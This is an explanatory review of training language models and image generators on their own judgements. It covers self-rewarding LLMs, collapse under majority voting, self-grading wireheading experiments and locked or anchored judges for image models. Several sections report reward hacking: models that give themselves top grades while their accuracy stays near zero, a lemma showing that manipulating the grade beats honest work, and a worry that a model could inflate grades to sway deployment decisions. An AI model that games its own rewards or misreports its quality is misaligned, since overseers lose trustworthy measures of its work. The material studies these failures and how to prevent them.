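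Both arguments apply to the size of the reward, but in the published formulas the baseline has no effect on the update. For each position in a text, the program samples several thoughts and subtracts their mean reward from each thought's reward. The baseline doesn't depend on the thought, so the subtraction cancels it. Suppose two thoughts give the next token log-probabilities of −1 and −2. With a baseline of −1.8 the rewards are 0.8 and −0.2, and with a baseline of −1.2 they are 0.2 and −0.8. In both cases the first thought is 0.5 above the mean and the second is 0.5 below it. A frozen, delayed or live baseline would therefore train the same policy. The choice affects only the reward shown on the training chart, which is useful for judging whether thoughts help at all.

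RLP is protected against self-agreement because the next token comes from an existing document, which training cannot change. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLP raised the average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Rewarding variety is another way to stop one answer from taking over. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong the incentive has to be. They use "exploration" for anything in the reward or the loss that keeps probability spread over many answers, and they analyse one problem at a time.

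Their simplest case has n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another attempt gives the same one, and a second term of strength c pulls the policy towards giving every answer equally often. Suppose one answer has share M and the others are equally likely. The leader's share then grows as long as

c < n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

For ten answers, this gives three ranges:

- If c is below 0.10, one answer takes the lead even when the policy starts out almost evenly spread.
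- If c is above 0.28, every policy returns to an even spread, including one that has already collapsed.
- In between, the result depends on the start. A leader with 20% of the attempts needs c above 0.18 to stop its growth, and one with 40% needs 0.27.

Preventing collapse is therefore easiest early in training. Preventing it under a majority vote takes much more exploration, because the most common answer earns the full reward even when its lead is small. With ten answers and 16 attempts per vote, the two boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77.

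Hwang and Hwang show that the learning rate does not move these boundaries if exploration goes through the same steps of the algorithm as the reward. Raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the policy collapses. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more. Practitioners usually apply it to the reward but not to the KL penalty, and the standard deviation falls as the attempts converge, so the penalty weakens relative to the reward during a collapse.

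The same division affects a bonus for rare answers. Take a group of G attempts in which all but one give the leading answer. The leader earns 1 from the vote and the odd one out earns 0. If the bonus is c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, the rare answer receives c · log(G − 1) more of it than the leader does. It comes out ahead when

c > 1/log(G − 1)

which is about 0.51 for 8 attempts and 0.29 for 32. This is the threshold that Hwang and Hwang derive for a bonus added before the division. A bonus added afterwards has to be two to three times as large, because the division has already magnified the reward from the vote.

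They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with TTRL on MATH-500. The measured thresholds were close to the predicted ones, and a large enough bonus before the division prevented collapse. The model was then more likely to find the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but a single attempt was right less often than with plain TTRL because the bonus also keeps the model producing wrong answers.

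Exploration that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that it preserves the order of the answers' probabilities, so if 109 is right but 142 is the most probable answer at the start, 142 is still the most probable at the end. The right answer stays among the attempts, where a separate checker could find it. The analysis covers one problem at a time, so it does not show how much exploration would stop a model from giving the same answer to every problem.

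## Language models that grade their own answers

A majority vote only works when final answers can match, and good essays rarely match. For open-ended requests, developers can instead ask a large language model (LLM) to grade an answer, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. If the judge is also the model in training, it grades its own answers. Whether this inflates the grades depends on how the training program uses them.

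### A judge that changes between rounds

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted a reward model that, unlike a frozen one, would improve along with the policy. They started from Llama 2 70B, which they call M0, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers to requests and 1,630 grading examples to make M1. A model wrote the grading examples, each of which gives a short justification and a score out of 5. The team kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

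One round of self-rewarding then has five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. M1 writes four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 grades each answer three times, adding up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the program averages the three grades.
4. The answer with the highest average becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If they tie, the program discards them.
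5. DPO trains M1 on these pairs, which produces M2.

In the next round, M2 writes and grades the answers that train M3. The scorer therefore stays fixed within a round and changes between rounds, like a target network that periodically receives a copy of the live weights.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2: wins over GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, all categories (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
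| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 judged the first two tests, so these gains do not rest on the model's grading of its own answers. Members of the team also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their votes favoured the later models. Yuan and colleagues used an outside model in training too, relying on Claude 2 to decide when to stop each DPO run.

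The last row contains the paper's most interesting claim, since the judge improved without new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following the instruction to grade. But the gain is only 3 points over two rounds, on a test set of 541 examples. The original grading examples, filtered using human rankings, had raised agreement by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

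As with GRPO, an equal rise in all the grades would not affect training, because the same answers would still be ranked best and worst. Only a change in the ranking matters, for example if the judge comes to prefer long answers. The average answer became more than twice as long between M1 and M3, and Yuan and colleagues say this may have contributed to the results. They left open whether reward hacking can occur in their method.

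Later work tried to extend the method to mathematics, where it had brought little improvement. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge its reasoning step by step instead of grading only the finished answer. A theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), replaces the written grade with a confidence reward, the log-probability that the current policy gives to the answer. If one answer starts out twice as likely as another, and each round of training adds the full difference in their rewards to the difference in their log-probabilities, the first becomes four times as likely as the other after one round and sixteen times after two, whether or not it is better.

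### When the grade is part of the action

In Yuan and colleagues' method, DPO makes some answers more likely than others but never trains the model to write a particular grade. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied what happens when training also reinforces the grade.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can model an agent that receives an observation o instead of seeing the state s of the world directly. The intended reward R*(s) depends on the state, but the observed reward R(o) depends only on the observation. An action is task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing the state. Other actions can change the observation directly, as when a robot covers its camera.

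Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that three conditions hold:

- A manipulating action a_w always gives an observed reward of 1.
- No task-focused action gives more than r_task on average, and r_task is below 1.
- The agent can choose a_w in every state.

The dominance lemma states that a_w is then worth more than any task-focused action in every state. To prove it, consider an agent that chooses a_w at every step. Like the chess agent that makes its utility function return 1, it gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). An agent that takes a task-focused action first gets at most r_task now and at most the best possible total afterwards, discounted by one step:

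r_task + γ/(1 − γ)

Manipulating from the start is worth 1/(1 − γ). This exceeds the value of taking one honest step first by at least 1 − r_task, which is above zero. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.4, the two values are 10 and at most 9.4.

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the conversation so far, and each action is a pair (y, g), where y is the answer the model writes and g is the grade between 0 and 1 that it gives that answer. The reward is g, so the pair (y, 1) gets the maximum reward for any answer y, including nonsense.

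The lemma predicts little about the answers. A perfect answer with a grade of 1 earns as much as nonsense with a grade of 1, so the objective gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The lemma does show that the best possible policy never grades imperfect work honestly, but it does not show whether training will find that policy.

### Three training conditions

Africa and Ting used REINFORCE to train Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

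| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts and differ only in the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's average reward on summarisation rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

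Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Inflation on summarisation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade. Inflation on sentiment was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, inflation on sentiment and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

The difference of 0.37 on summarisation probably reflects both higher grades and worse summaries. If accuracy in the Honest condition was about 0.20, as in the control condition, the grades in that condition averaged about 0.75, compared with 0.97 in the Selfgrade condition. About 0.22 of the difference would then come from the grades and 0.15 from the summaries.

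The update rule explains the rise in grades. Suppose the model gives grades of 1 and 0.5 equally often, regardless of the answer, and the baseline is their average of 0.75. A grade of 1 then has an advantage of +0.25 and a grade of 0.5 has one of −0.25, so training makes the higher grade more likely. Once nearly every grade is 1, the baseline is also close to 1, so almost no training signal remains for the grade or the answer, and the model's ability stays about where it is.

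A model can inflate its grades while still doing the task. Mistral-7B got 75% of the arithmetic problems right while overstating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because the expected reward from honest work is lower there. This is consistent with the lemma, in which the advantage of manipulation is at least 1 − r_task and is therefore large when honest scores are low. On very easy problems, a model that is always right could accurately give itself a 1, and the lemma would not apply.

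### Overconfidence without an incentive

The 0.55 in the Honest condition shows that a model can overrate its work when it gains nothing by doing so. Removing the incentive does not supply a correction. For a given answer y with external score r(y) and baseline b, the average training signal on the grade is

E[(r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(g | y)] = 0

because r(y) and b do not depend on g. This is the same identity that makes decoupled approval work. Training therefore rewards neither honest nor inflated grades, although updates to the answers can still shift the grades through the shared weights. A designer who wants accurate grades has to reward accuracy in grading, for instance by penalising the distance between g and r(y).

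Some of this overconfidence may also come from ROUGE's scale. A good summary can score low because its wording differs from the reference, so a fair judge might give it 0.7 where ROUGE gives 0.2. How the gap differs between conditions is therefore more informative than its absolute size.

The experiment was small. It used two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the manipulation consisted of writing a high number. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might resist this manipulation or find subtler versions. They also worry that a model aware of its situation could inflate grades to influence later decisions, such as whether to deploy it, even if the grades did not affect its reward. Their experiment did not test this.

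### Why freezing the grader would change the experiment

When a policy and its judge share weights, designers can usually freeze a copy of the judge. Here that would replace the problem with a different one, because the policy outputs the grade g as part of its action. The reward rule, "reward equals g", is already fixed, so there is nothing in it to freeze. A stop-gradient on the reward also has no effect, because REINFORCE already treats the reward as a constant.

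If a frozen copy of the model wrote the grade instead, the policy would no longer choose g, so it could not take the lemma's manipulating action, (y, 1). The policy could still learn to write summaries that the copy overrates, but that is exploiting a fixed scorer. A successful run with a frozen grader would therefore show that removing the policy's control over its grade helps, not that self-grading becomes safe when the weights are frozen.

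The Honest condition also removes this control, but does so by taking the reward from outside the model. Africa and Ting did not test a frozen grader, so their results do not show how much a policy would gain by exploiting one.

### The self-confirming loop

The self-grading experiment rewards the policy directly for high grades. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) study errors that arise even without that reward. When a model scores its own attempts, it tends to overrate the mistakes it is most confident about, and training then makes those mistakes more likely.

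They measure this with three quantities, mostly for rewards based on agreement between attempts. Let r be the reward used in training, r* the reward an answer key would give, and r′ the reward that the policy's own attempts would give. For a group of attempts at one problem:

- Noise is the average of |r − r*|.
- Coupling is 1 minus the average of |r − r′|. It equals 1 when the policy alone decides the reward.
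- Skew compares two ratios. The first is the total under-reward divided by the total over-reward, and the second is the number of right attempts divided by the number of wrong ones. Skew is the first minus the second, and a negative value means that the scorer over-rewards more than evenly spread errors would.

In the earlier example, eight attempts gave the answer 142 four times, 109 twice, and 33 and 0 once each. If 109 is right, a majority vote wrongly rewards four attempts and wrongly denies a reward to two, so the noise is 6/8 = 0.75. Rewarding each attempt by its answer's share of the group lowers the noise to about 0.47, because attempts that answered 142 get 0.5 and those that answered 109 get 0.25. Such soft rewards are less noisy when the majority is wrong, but they give correct answers less than full credit when it is right.

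Skew makes sense for a majority vote only over several problems. On this problem alone it is 2/4 − 2/6 = +0.17, which by the definition counts as under-rewarding, although most of the errors are over-rewards. If we add a second problem on which seven of eight attempts are right and the vote makes no errors, skew over both problems is 2/4 − 9/7 = −0.79. The vote rewards the wrong answers on the first problem and the right answers on the second, which is the pattern that concerns Tan and colleagues.

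### Which reward errors do the most damage

To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on made-up arithmetic problems with known answers and added errors to the correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, over-rewarding hurt more than under-rewarding. Stronger coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

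They then trained the model on its own majority votes and used the answer key to correct some of the errors.

| Correction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting every over-reward works so well because all attempts then earn 0 when the majority is wrong, so the problem has no effect under GRPO. The model learns only from problems where the vote is right. Correcting every under-reward means the right attempts are rewarded, but the wrong majority is still rewarded too, so training still reinforces the mistake.

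The table compares unequal numbers of errors. When the majority answer is wrong, at least as many attempts gave it as gave the right answer, so over-rewards outnumber under-rewards unless the two answers tie. The experiment with constant noise is better evidence that an over-reward does more damage than an under-reward of the same size.

### Two policies that score each other's attempts

Tan and colleagues propose a remedy called reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), which trains several policies and pools their answers. By default there are two policies, which start from the same model but train on different problems. For each problem, each policy writes eight answers, and the most common of the sixteen becomes the leading answer.

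An attempt whose answer has share p of the pool earns

(1 − α) · p + α · [1 if it gives the leading answer, otherwise 0]

where α is the ensemble's confidence in the leading answer. If α is 0.6, an attempt at a leading answer with half the pool earns 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, and one at an answer with a quarter of the pool earns 0.1. When confidence is low, the method also trains on fewer of the attempts that give the leading answer. After training, it merges the policies' weights into one model.

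The table compares RLER with a policy that judges its own attempts and with one trained on its own majority votes. Each figure is the average percentage of correct answers on that model's tests.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Self-judging | Majority vote | RLER, two policies | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 41.5 | 48.3 | 57.4 | 69.2 | 93.2 |
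| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 30.7 | 41.7 | 48.4 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 25.7 | 13.4 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BigMath | 13.5 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed subjects | 48.7 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 56.4 |

Self-judging did worse than majority voting in every row, and on the two harder mathematics sets it left the model worse than before training. Judging was less coupled to the policy overall than voting, but Tan and colleagues found that the coupling could stay high on wrong attempts, where it does harm.

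Most of RLER's benefit comes from pooling votes across policies. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 57.4% with a single policy's vote, 67.6% with a plain majority vote over four policies' attempts, and 71.5% with the four-policy version of RLER.

Pooling reduces errors that only one policy makes. If both policies make the same mistake, it still wins the vote, and policies that begin as copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes. The joint vote's advantage over the average single policy also shrank during the DAPO run, from about 5 percentage points to about 2 by the end, and might shrink further in longer runs. However, RLER improved steadily as the training set grew from about 8,000 problems to about a million, while the single-policy method was less stable.

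### One model as policy and judge in large systems

Large developers have used this kind of self-judgement in their released models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes having the model judge its own answers to open-ended questions several times and using the combined votes as feedback. On RewardBench, the test for reward models, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 87.0% with a single judgement and 89.6% with six votes. Voting reduces the randomness in the model's judgements but does not remove a bias that affects every vote.

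Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, gives a fuller account in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). For mathematics, programming and similar tasks, the reward comes from checks such as comparing an answer with a known one or running code against tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compares its own answers in pairs and ranks them. Moonshot trained K2 as a judge, using preference data, before reinforcement learning began.

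Two outside sources constrain the judge's grades. The first is a set of written criteria, or rubrics. Some describe the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, some target known forms of reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. The rubrics only limit K2's discretion, because it can still weigh them against its own prior judgement.

The other is continual training of the critic, Moonshot's name for K2 in its role as judge. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps attempting tasks that a program can check, and Moonshot uses these fresh attempts to update the critic. An attempt at a mathematics problem, for example, has a known result against which the critic's opinion can be checked. The updates also keep the critic familiar with the policy's latest outputs, which addresses staleness. Unlike the second round of self-rewarding in the work of Yuan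 and colleagues, each update brings new evidence from outside the model.

That evidence applies only indirectly to essays and stories. Moonshot expects better judgement on checkable tasks to carry over to subjective ones, which is plausible for skills such as spotting a contradiction. But if the critic overrates flattery, which does not help solve an equation, the mathematics problems may never expose the error, and only the rubrics or human checks would catch it.

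Moonshot also guards against a problem related to inflated grades. When a task asks for a text that meets certain conditions, a model might simply claim in its answer that it has met them. A program checks conditions such as length, a language model judges the less precise ones, and an additional check looks for false claims of success.

For its next model, described in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot extended this work with generative reward models, which are language models that write evaluations. It used them in addition to verified rewards for chat, coding, search and other tasks, with several alternative rubrics to keep the policy from overfitting to one. Moonshot does not say that these reward models are the same model as the policy being trained. For one set of visual puzzles, it names Kimi K2, the earlier model from which K2.5 was built, as the judge.

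## An image generator that shares weights with its judge

Self-grading can fail because the policy exploits its judge or because training changes the judge, and few of the language-model studies separate these causes. Chen and Pan separated them using an image generator that scores its own pictures. They trained it with a judge that was either frozen or shared weights with the policy, and kept the rest of the training the same. They studied a failure they call self-verifier capture, in which the model's scores for its own images rise while independent measures of quality fall.

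### Generating and judging with one model

Their main test model, Scale-RAE, uses a design that Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the prompt and passes a representation of it to a diffusion transformer with 2.4 billion parameters. The transformer starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a grid of feature vectors, which a separate decoder can turn into pixels.

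Scale-RAE generates the same kind of features that its language model receives for a photograph, so the language model can evaluate a generated image before it is decoded into pixels. Many other image generators produce features that their language model cannot read. The program scores an image by asking the language model whether the image matches the prompt and taking the logit of the answer "Yes".

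This judge's scores are useful even without training on them. Tong and colleagues generated 32 images per prompt with a larger version of the model and kept the four with the highest scores. This raised the result from 53.2 to 64.3 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

### How the judge changes without a reward gradient

Chen and Pan trained the model with GRPO, using 12 images per prompt. They left the original weights alone and trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, in both the language model and the diffusion transformer. If φ stands for the language model's adapter, the two kinds of judge are

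shared judge = original language model + φ

frozen judge = original language model

The policy uses φ in both cases. GRPO passes no gradient through the judge, but φ affects both how the language model represents a prompt for the diffusion transformer and how it processes a finished image. An update adjusts φ to make high-scoring images more likely, and a shared judge then scores the next images with the adjusted φ.

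The change in the judge's scores is harmless as long as the judge still ranks good images above bad ones, so Chen and Pan measured its ranking ability separately.

### Two rewards and two kinds of judge

The experiment tested both kinds of judge with each of two rewards. The semantic reward is the "Yes" score. For the denoising reward, the program adds noise to a finished image's features, and the diffusion transformer predicts how to remove it. A smaller error gives a higher reward. This reward measures how well the generator can reconstruct its own output, not whether the output matches the prompt. Of the two denoising judges, only the shared one uses the diffusion transformer's adapter.

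All four combinations trained the same adapters for 2,000 updates, with five random seeds each. The training prompts were captions of photographs, and the team removed any that closely resembled the test prompts.

For an independent measure, Chen and Pan averaged the scores of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, three published models that predict which images people prefer. This panel shares no weights with the generator and was not used in training these runs. They also tested the final models on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, which uses longer and more detailed prompts. The table gives the change in GenEval points from the original model's score of 49.5, and the variety among images for the same prompt, scaled so that the original model scores 1.

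| Reward | Judge | Change in GenEval | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

DPG-Bench scores also fell under the semantic reward, by 3.0 points with the frozen judge and 3.9 with the shared one.

### Exploiting a judge that cannot change

The frozen semantic judge computed the same function throughout training, so the 7.6-point loss can only come from the generator exploiting the judge. The loss was well above the 4-point threshold that Chen and Pan had set in advance. In all five runs, the judge's scores rose and the panel's fell, much as happens when a generator overoptimises against a separate reward model.

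The images still looked normal. Chen and Pan estimated each image's probability under the original model, and the average was within the range that covers 95% of that model's own images. The errors were in what the images showed. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck appeared as a van.

Human raters noticed the same kind of error. Three people who did not know the purpose of the study compared images for 100 prompts. Excluding ties, they judged the original model's image more faithful to the prompt 68% of the time against the frozen-judge model and 74% against the shared-judge model. When they found the trained model's image less faithful, they most often blamed an action or pose, then a spatial relation. They had no clear preference on rendering quality.

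The denoising runs used the same training procedure and lost much more variety in their images, yet their GenEval scores hardly changed. This helps rule out two other explanations, that the procedure itself damaged the model whatever the reward and that the images became too alike. However, the denoising runs raised their own reward very little. They show that this training does not always harm the model, but not that a denoising judge would still work under stronger optimisation.

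### What sharing the weights added

To isolate the effect of sharing weights, Chen and Pan compared the shared and frozen semantic runs. For each run, they put the model's own score and the panel's score on a common scale, then subtracted the change in the panel's score from the rise in the model's own. The differences ranged from 1.93 to 2.99 with the frozen judge and from 4.85 to 6.51 with the shared one. If sharing made no difference, the chance that all five shared runs would have larger differences than all five frozen runs would be 1 in 252.

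This comparison alone does not show that the shared judge got worse at judging. In the shared runs, the model's own score comes from the changing judge, so a uniform and harmless rise in that judge's scores would also widen the difference.

A second test avoids this problem. Before training, the team assembled 300 prompts, each with one image that satisfied it and one that did not. The judge scored these same images at several points during training. The team measured the probability that the judge scored a good image above a bad one, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing.

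| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Shared, median of five runs | 0.812 | 0.630 |

The frozen judge's weights and the images stayed the same, so its result could not change and serves as a check that nothing else in the test had shifted. The shared judge lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, and the five runs ended between 0.610 and 0.669. It did worst, at 0.585, on images that almost matched the prompt. These cases probably matter most, because the 12 images that GRPO compares are all attempts at the same prompt.

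Together, the two tests are good evidence of rewriting. How much it adds to the damage depends on the measure. On GenEval, most of the loss also occurs with a frozen judge, and sharing adds only 1.8 points. By the panel's scores, in a separate set of runs, the loss with a shared judge was about twice the loss with a frozen one (1.19 compared with 0.58).

The frozen judge was therefore the safer choice here, whereas with confidence rewards the frozen scorer failed and the online one did not.

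### A frozen judge that goes stale

Although the frozen judge ranked the 300 old pairs as well as ever, it became much less reliable on the policy's new images. Chen and Pan measured its agreement with the panel by rank correlation, which is 1 when two scorers put images in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. On the images the policy was producing at the time, agreement fell steadily from 0.76 at the start to 0.18 at the end as the policy moved away from the original model.

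Some of this decline probably reflects the policy exploiting the judge. The policy learns to produce images that the judge overrates, which are by definition images on which the judge and a better scorer disagree.

Chen and Pan then tried refreshing the judge between five rounds of 2,000 policy updates. For each refresh, they trained the judge on the policy's latest images, using the judge's own labels, and froze it again. Agreement recovered after each refresh and then decayed, and peak agreement fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

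The new images brought the judge up to date with what the policy was producing, but the labels contained no outside evidence about which images were good. The experiment used only three seeds and did not test labels from the panel or from people, so it does not show that refreshing always fails. Fresh outside labels did help in the repeated rounds of RLHF.

### Locking a snapshot of the judge

Chen and Pan propose a fix in which the judge shares the policy's weights for the first 250 updates. The program then saves a snapshot of the judge and uses it for all later scores, while the policy's adapters keep training. The initial sharing is meant to let the judge adapt to the policy's early changes, so that it becomes outdated later than a judge frozen at the start.

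They compared this locked judge with three alternatives in a new set of runs, including an EMA copy of the live judge with β = 0.99. The table gives medians over five seeds. Its second column shows how much further the model's own score diverged from the panel's than it did with a frozen judge.

| Judge | Extra divergence from sharing | Loss on the 300 pairs | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|---|
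| Live | 3.42 | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| EMA copy | 1.96 | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Locked after 250 updates | 0.37 | 0.056 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | −0.01 | 0 | −0.58 |

Locking reduced the shared-weight effect by 89%, from 3.42 to 0.37. The EMA copy reduced it by 43%. The copy lagged by only about 99 updates in a run of 2,000, so most of the rewriting still reached it. A slower copy would behave more like a frozen judge, but Chen and Pan tested only this one.

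Even with the rewriting largely gone, the panel score fell by 0.54, more than three times the 0.17 that the team allowed for random variation. On GenEval, the model with the locked judge finished at 44.9, below its original 49.5.

The evidence for the warm-up is mixed. By the panel's scores, a judge frozen after 250 updates did no better than one frozen from the start, and the warm-up had already reduced its ranking ability. However, the GenEval score fell by 4.6 points with the warm-up, compared with 7.6 in the earlier runs with a judge frozen from the start.

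### Adding scores from outside the model

Chen and Pan used the panel as an external anchor to limit the remaining exploitation. Once the judge is locked, the program decodes a small share of the images and replaces the judge's scores for them with scores from the panel. Because the two scales differ, the program first finds where each image's panel score would rank among those of the original model's images, then converts that rank to a standard scale. An image that beats 84% of the original model's images gets a score of about +1.

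The table shows how the panel score changed when the program anchored different shares of the images.

| Images with a panel score | Shared judge | Locked judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.19 | −0.54 |
| One in 64 | −0.98 | −0.36 |
| One in 16 | −0.59 | −0.03 |
| One in 4 | −0.27 | +0.14 |

Anchoring one image in 16 eliminated nearly all of the loss with a locked judge, but even one in four was not enough with a shared judge, because the anchors had to counter rewriting of the judge as well as exploitation of it. The scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench are better evidence that the repair works than the panel's scores, since the panel also supplied the anchors.

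The full method adds two refinements. In the first, the locked judge scores the finished features and three copies mixed with increasing amounts of noise, and the program adds the four scores. To score well, an image has to remain recognisable through the noise, which leaves the policy fewer ways to exploit the judge. This step requires no decoding, so it takes little extra time.

The second refinement decides which images to anchor. For each image, the program computes

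h = live judge's score − locked judge's score

The two judges were identical when the snapshot was saved, so h measures how much the live judge's assessment of that kind of image has changed since then. The live judge no longer supplies rewards, but its drift helps to find problems. At each update, the program averages h² over the 12 images and smooths the result over time. When the smoothed value is high compared with the last 200 updates, the program sends the three images with the largest h to the panel. To anchor one image in 16, it sets the threshold so that about a quarter of updates qualify, since each qualifying update contributes three of its 12 images.

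The program also uses the anchored images to correct the scores of the others. It fits a line that predicts, from h, how far the panel's score will be from the locked judge's:

correction = b₀ + b₁ · h

The fitted b₁ was negative, so images that the live judge had come to overrate lost the most. For example, if b₁ were −0.4, an image with h = 2 would lose 0.8 and one with h = 0.5 would lose 0.2, which can change their order within the group.

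Placing the anchors this way, instead of on a fixed schedule, helped more when outside scores were scarcer. It added 0.2 GenEval points when the panel scored one image in four, 1.7 at one in 16, and 3.4 at one in 64.

### A KL penalty as an alternative

A KL penalty would be simpler than anchoring. Chen and Pan tested seven strengths of penalty without any anchors.

| Training | Rise in the model's own score | Change in panel score |
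|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.89 | −1.19 |
| Penalty of 0.3 | 2.39 | −0.64 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 1.76 | −0.48 |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Locked judge, 1/16 anchored, no penalty | 1.9 | −0.03 |

A stronger penalty reduced the damage, but also everything else the policy learned. None of the 35 runs kept the panel score within 0.17 of its starting value while raising the model's own score by at least 1.9, as the anchored runs typically did. Chen and Pan explain that the penalty discourages images that would be unusual for the original model, which the exploiting images are not.

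However, the comparison is biased against the penalty, because all the penalised runs used a shared judge and so suffered from rewriting as well. No run combined a penalty with a locked judge. A rise in the model's own score is also a doubtful measure of learning, since the experiment is about how such a rise can mislead.

### Final scores on two generators

Chen and Pan repeated the main comparisons on Show-o2, a generator with about 1.5 billion parameters and a different architecture. They also trained both models on scores that a separate judge, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave each decoded image. In the table, GE stands for GenEval and DPG for DPG-Bench.

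| Source of the reward | Images scored externally | Scale-RAE: GE | Scale-RAE: DPG | Show-o2: GE | Show-o2: DPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 49.5 | 76.9 | 73.0 | 85.0 |
| Locked judge alone | None | 44.9 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| Panel alone | All | 51.5 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | All | 56.0 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 85.9 |
| Locked judge with basic anchors | 1/16 | 54.4 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 85.5 |
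| Full method | 1/32 | 57.5 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 86.1 |
| Full method | 1/16 | 60.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 | 86.5 |

The full method beat training with the separate judge on both models while sending only one image in 16 to an outside scorer. On Scale-RAE, each update took 2.9 seconds instead of 10.4. Human raters judged its images more faithful than those of the model trained with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 61% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

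With only basic anchors, both models improved on their original scores but still scored below the versions trained with the separate judge. Scoring noisy copies closed that gap, and raised Scale-RAE's GenEval score from 54.4 to 58.5 even with anchors on a fixed schedule. Chen and Pan did not refine the separate judge in a comparable way, so the result shows that the full method is efficient, but not that self-judging is better than using a separate judge.

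Scale-RAE's GenEval score with basic anchors fell as the panel judged more images, from 54.4 when 1/16 of images were anchored to 53.1 at 1/4 and 51.5 when all were. Yet the panel's own score rose most when it judged every image. The panel is a set of frozen scorers, which the policy can also exploit. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ready-made image rewards are open to reward hacking because they capture only part of what people want. Sparse anchors seem to work partly because they give the policy few chances to learn the panel's errors.

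### Generators that improved on their own scores

Other teams have reported steady gains from training image generators on the generators' own judgement. In *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained X-Omni for 12,000 steps and raised its GenEval score from 68 to 81. X-Omni's current weights supplied the reward, as with the shared judge, yet its scores on six tests of image understanding barely changed. In *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a 5% gain on GenEval for Janus-Pro-7B.

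Both teams used as the reward the probability that the model assigns to the words of the prompt when given the image, whereas Chen and Pan's reward came from asking whether the image matches the prompt. If the prompt mentions two cats and the image shows five, the word "two" becomes less probable.

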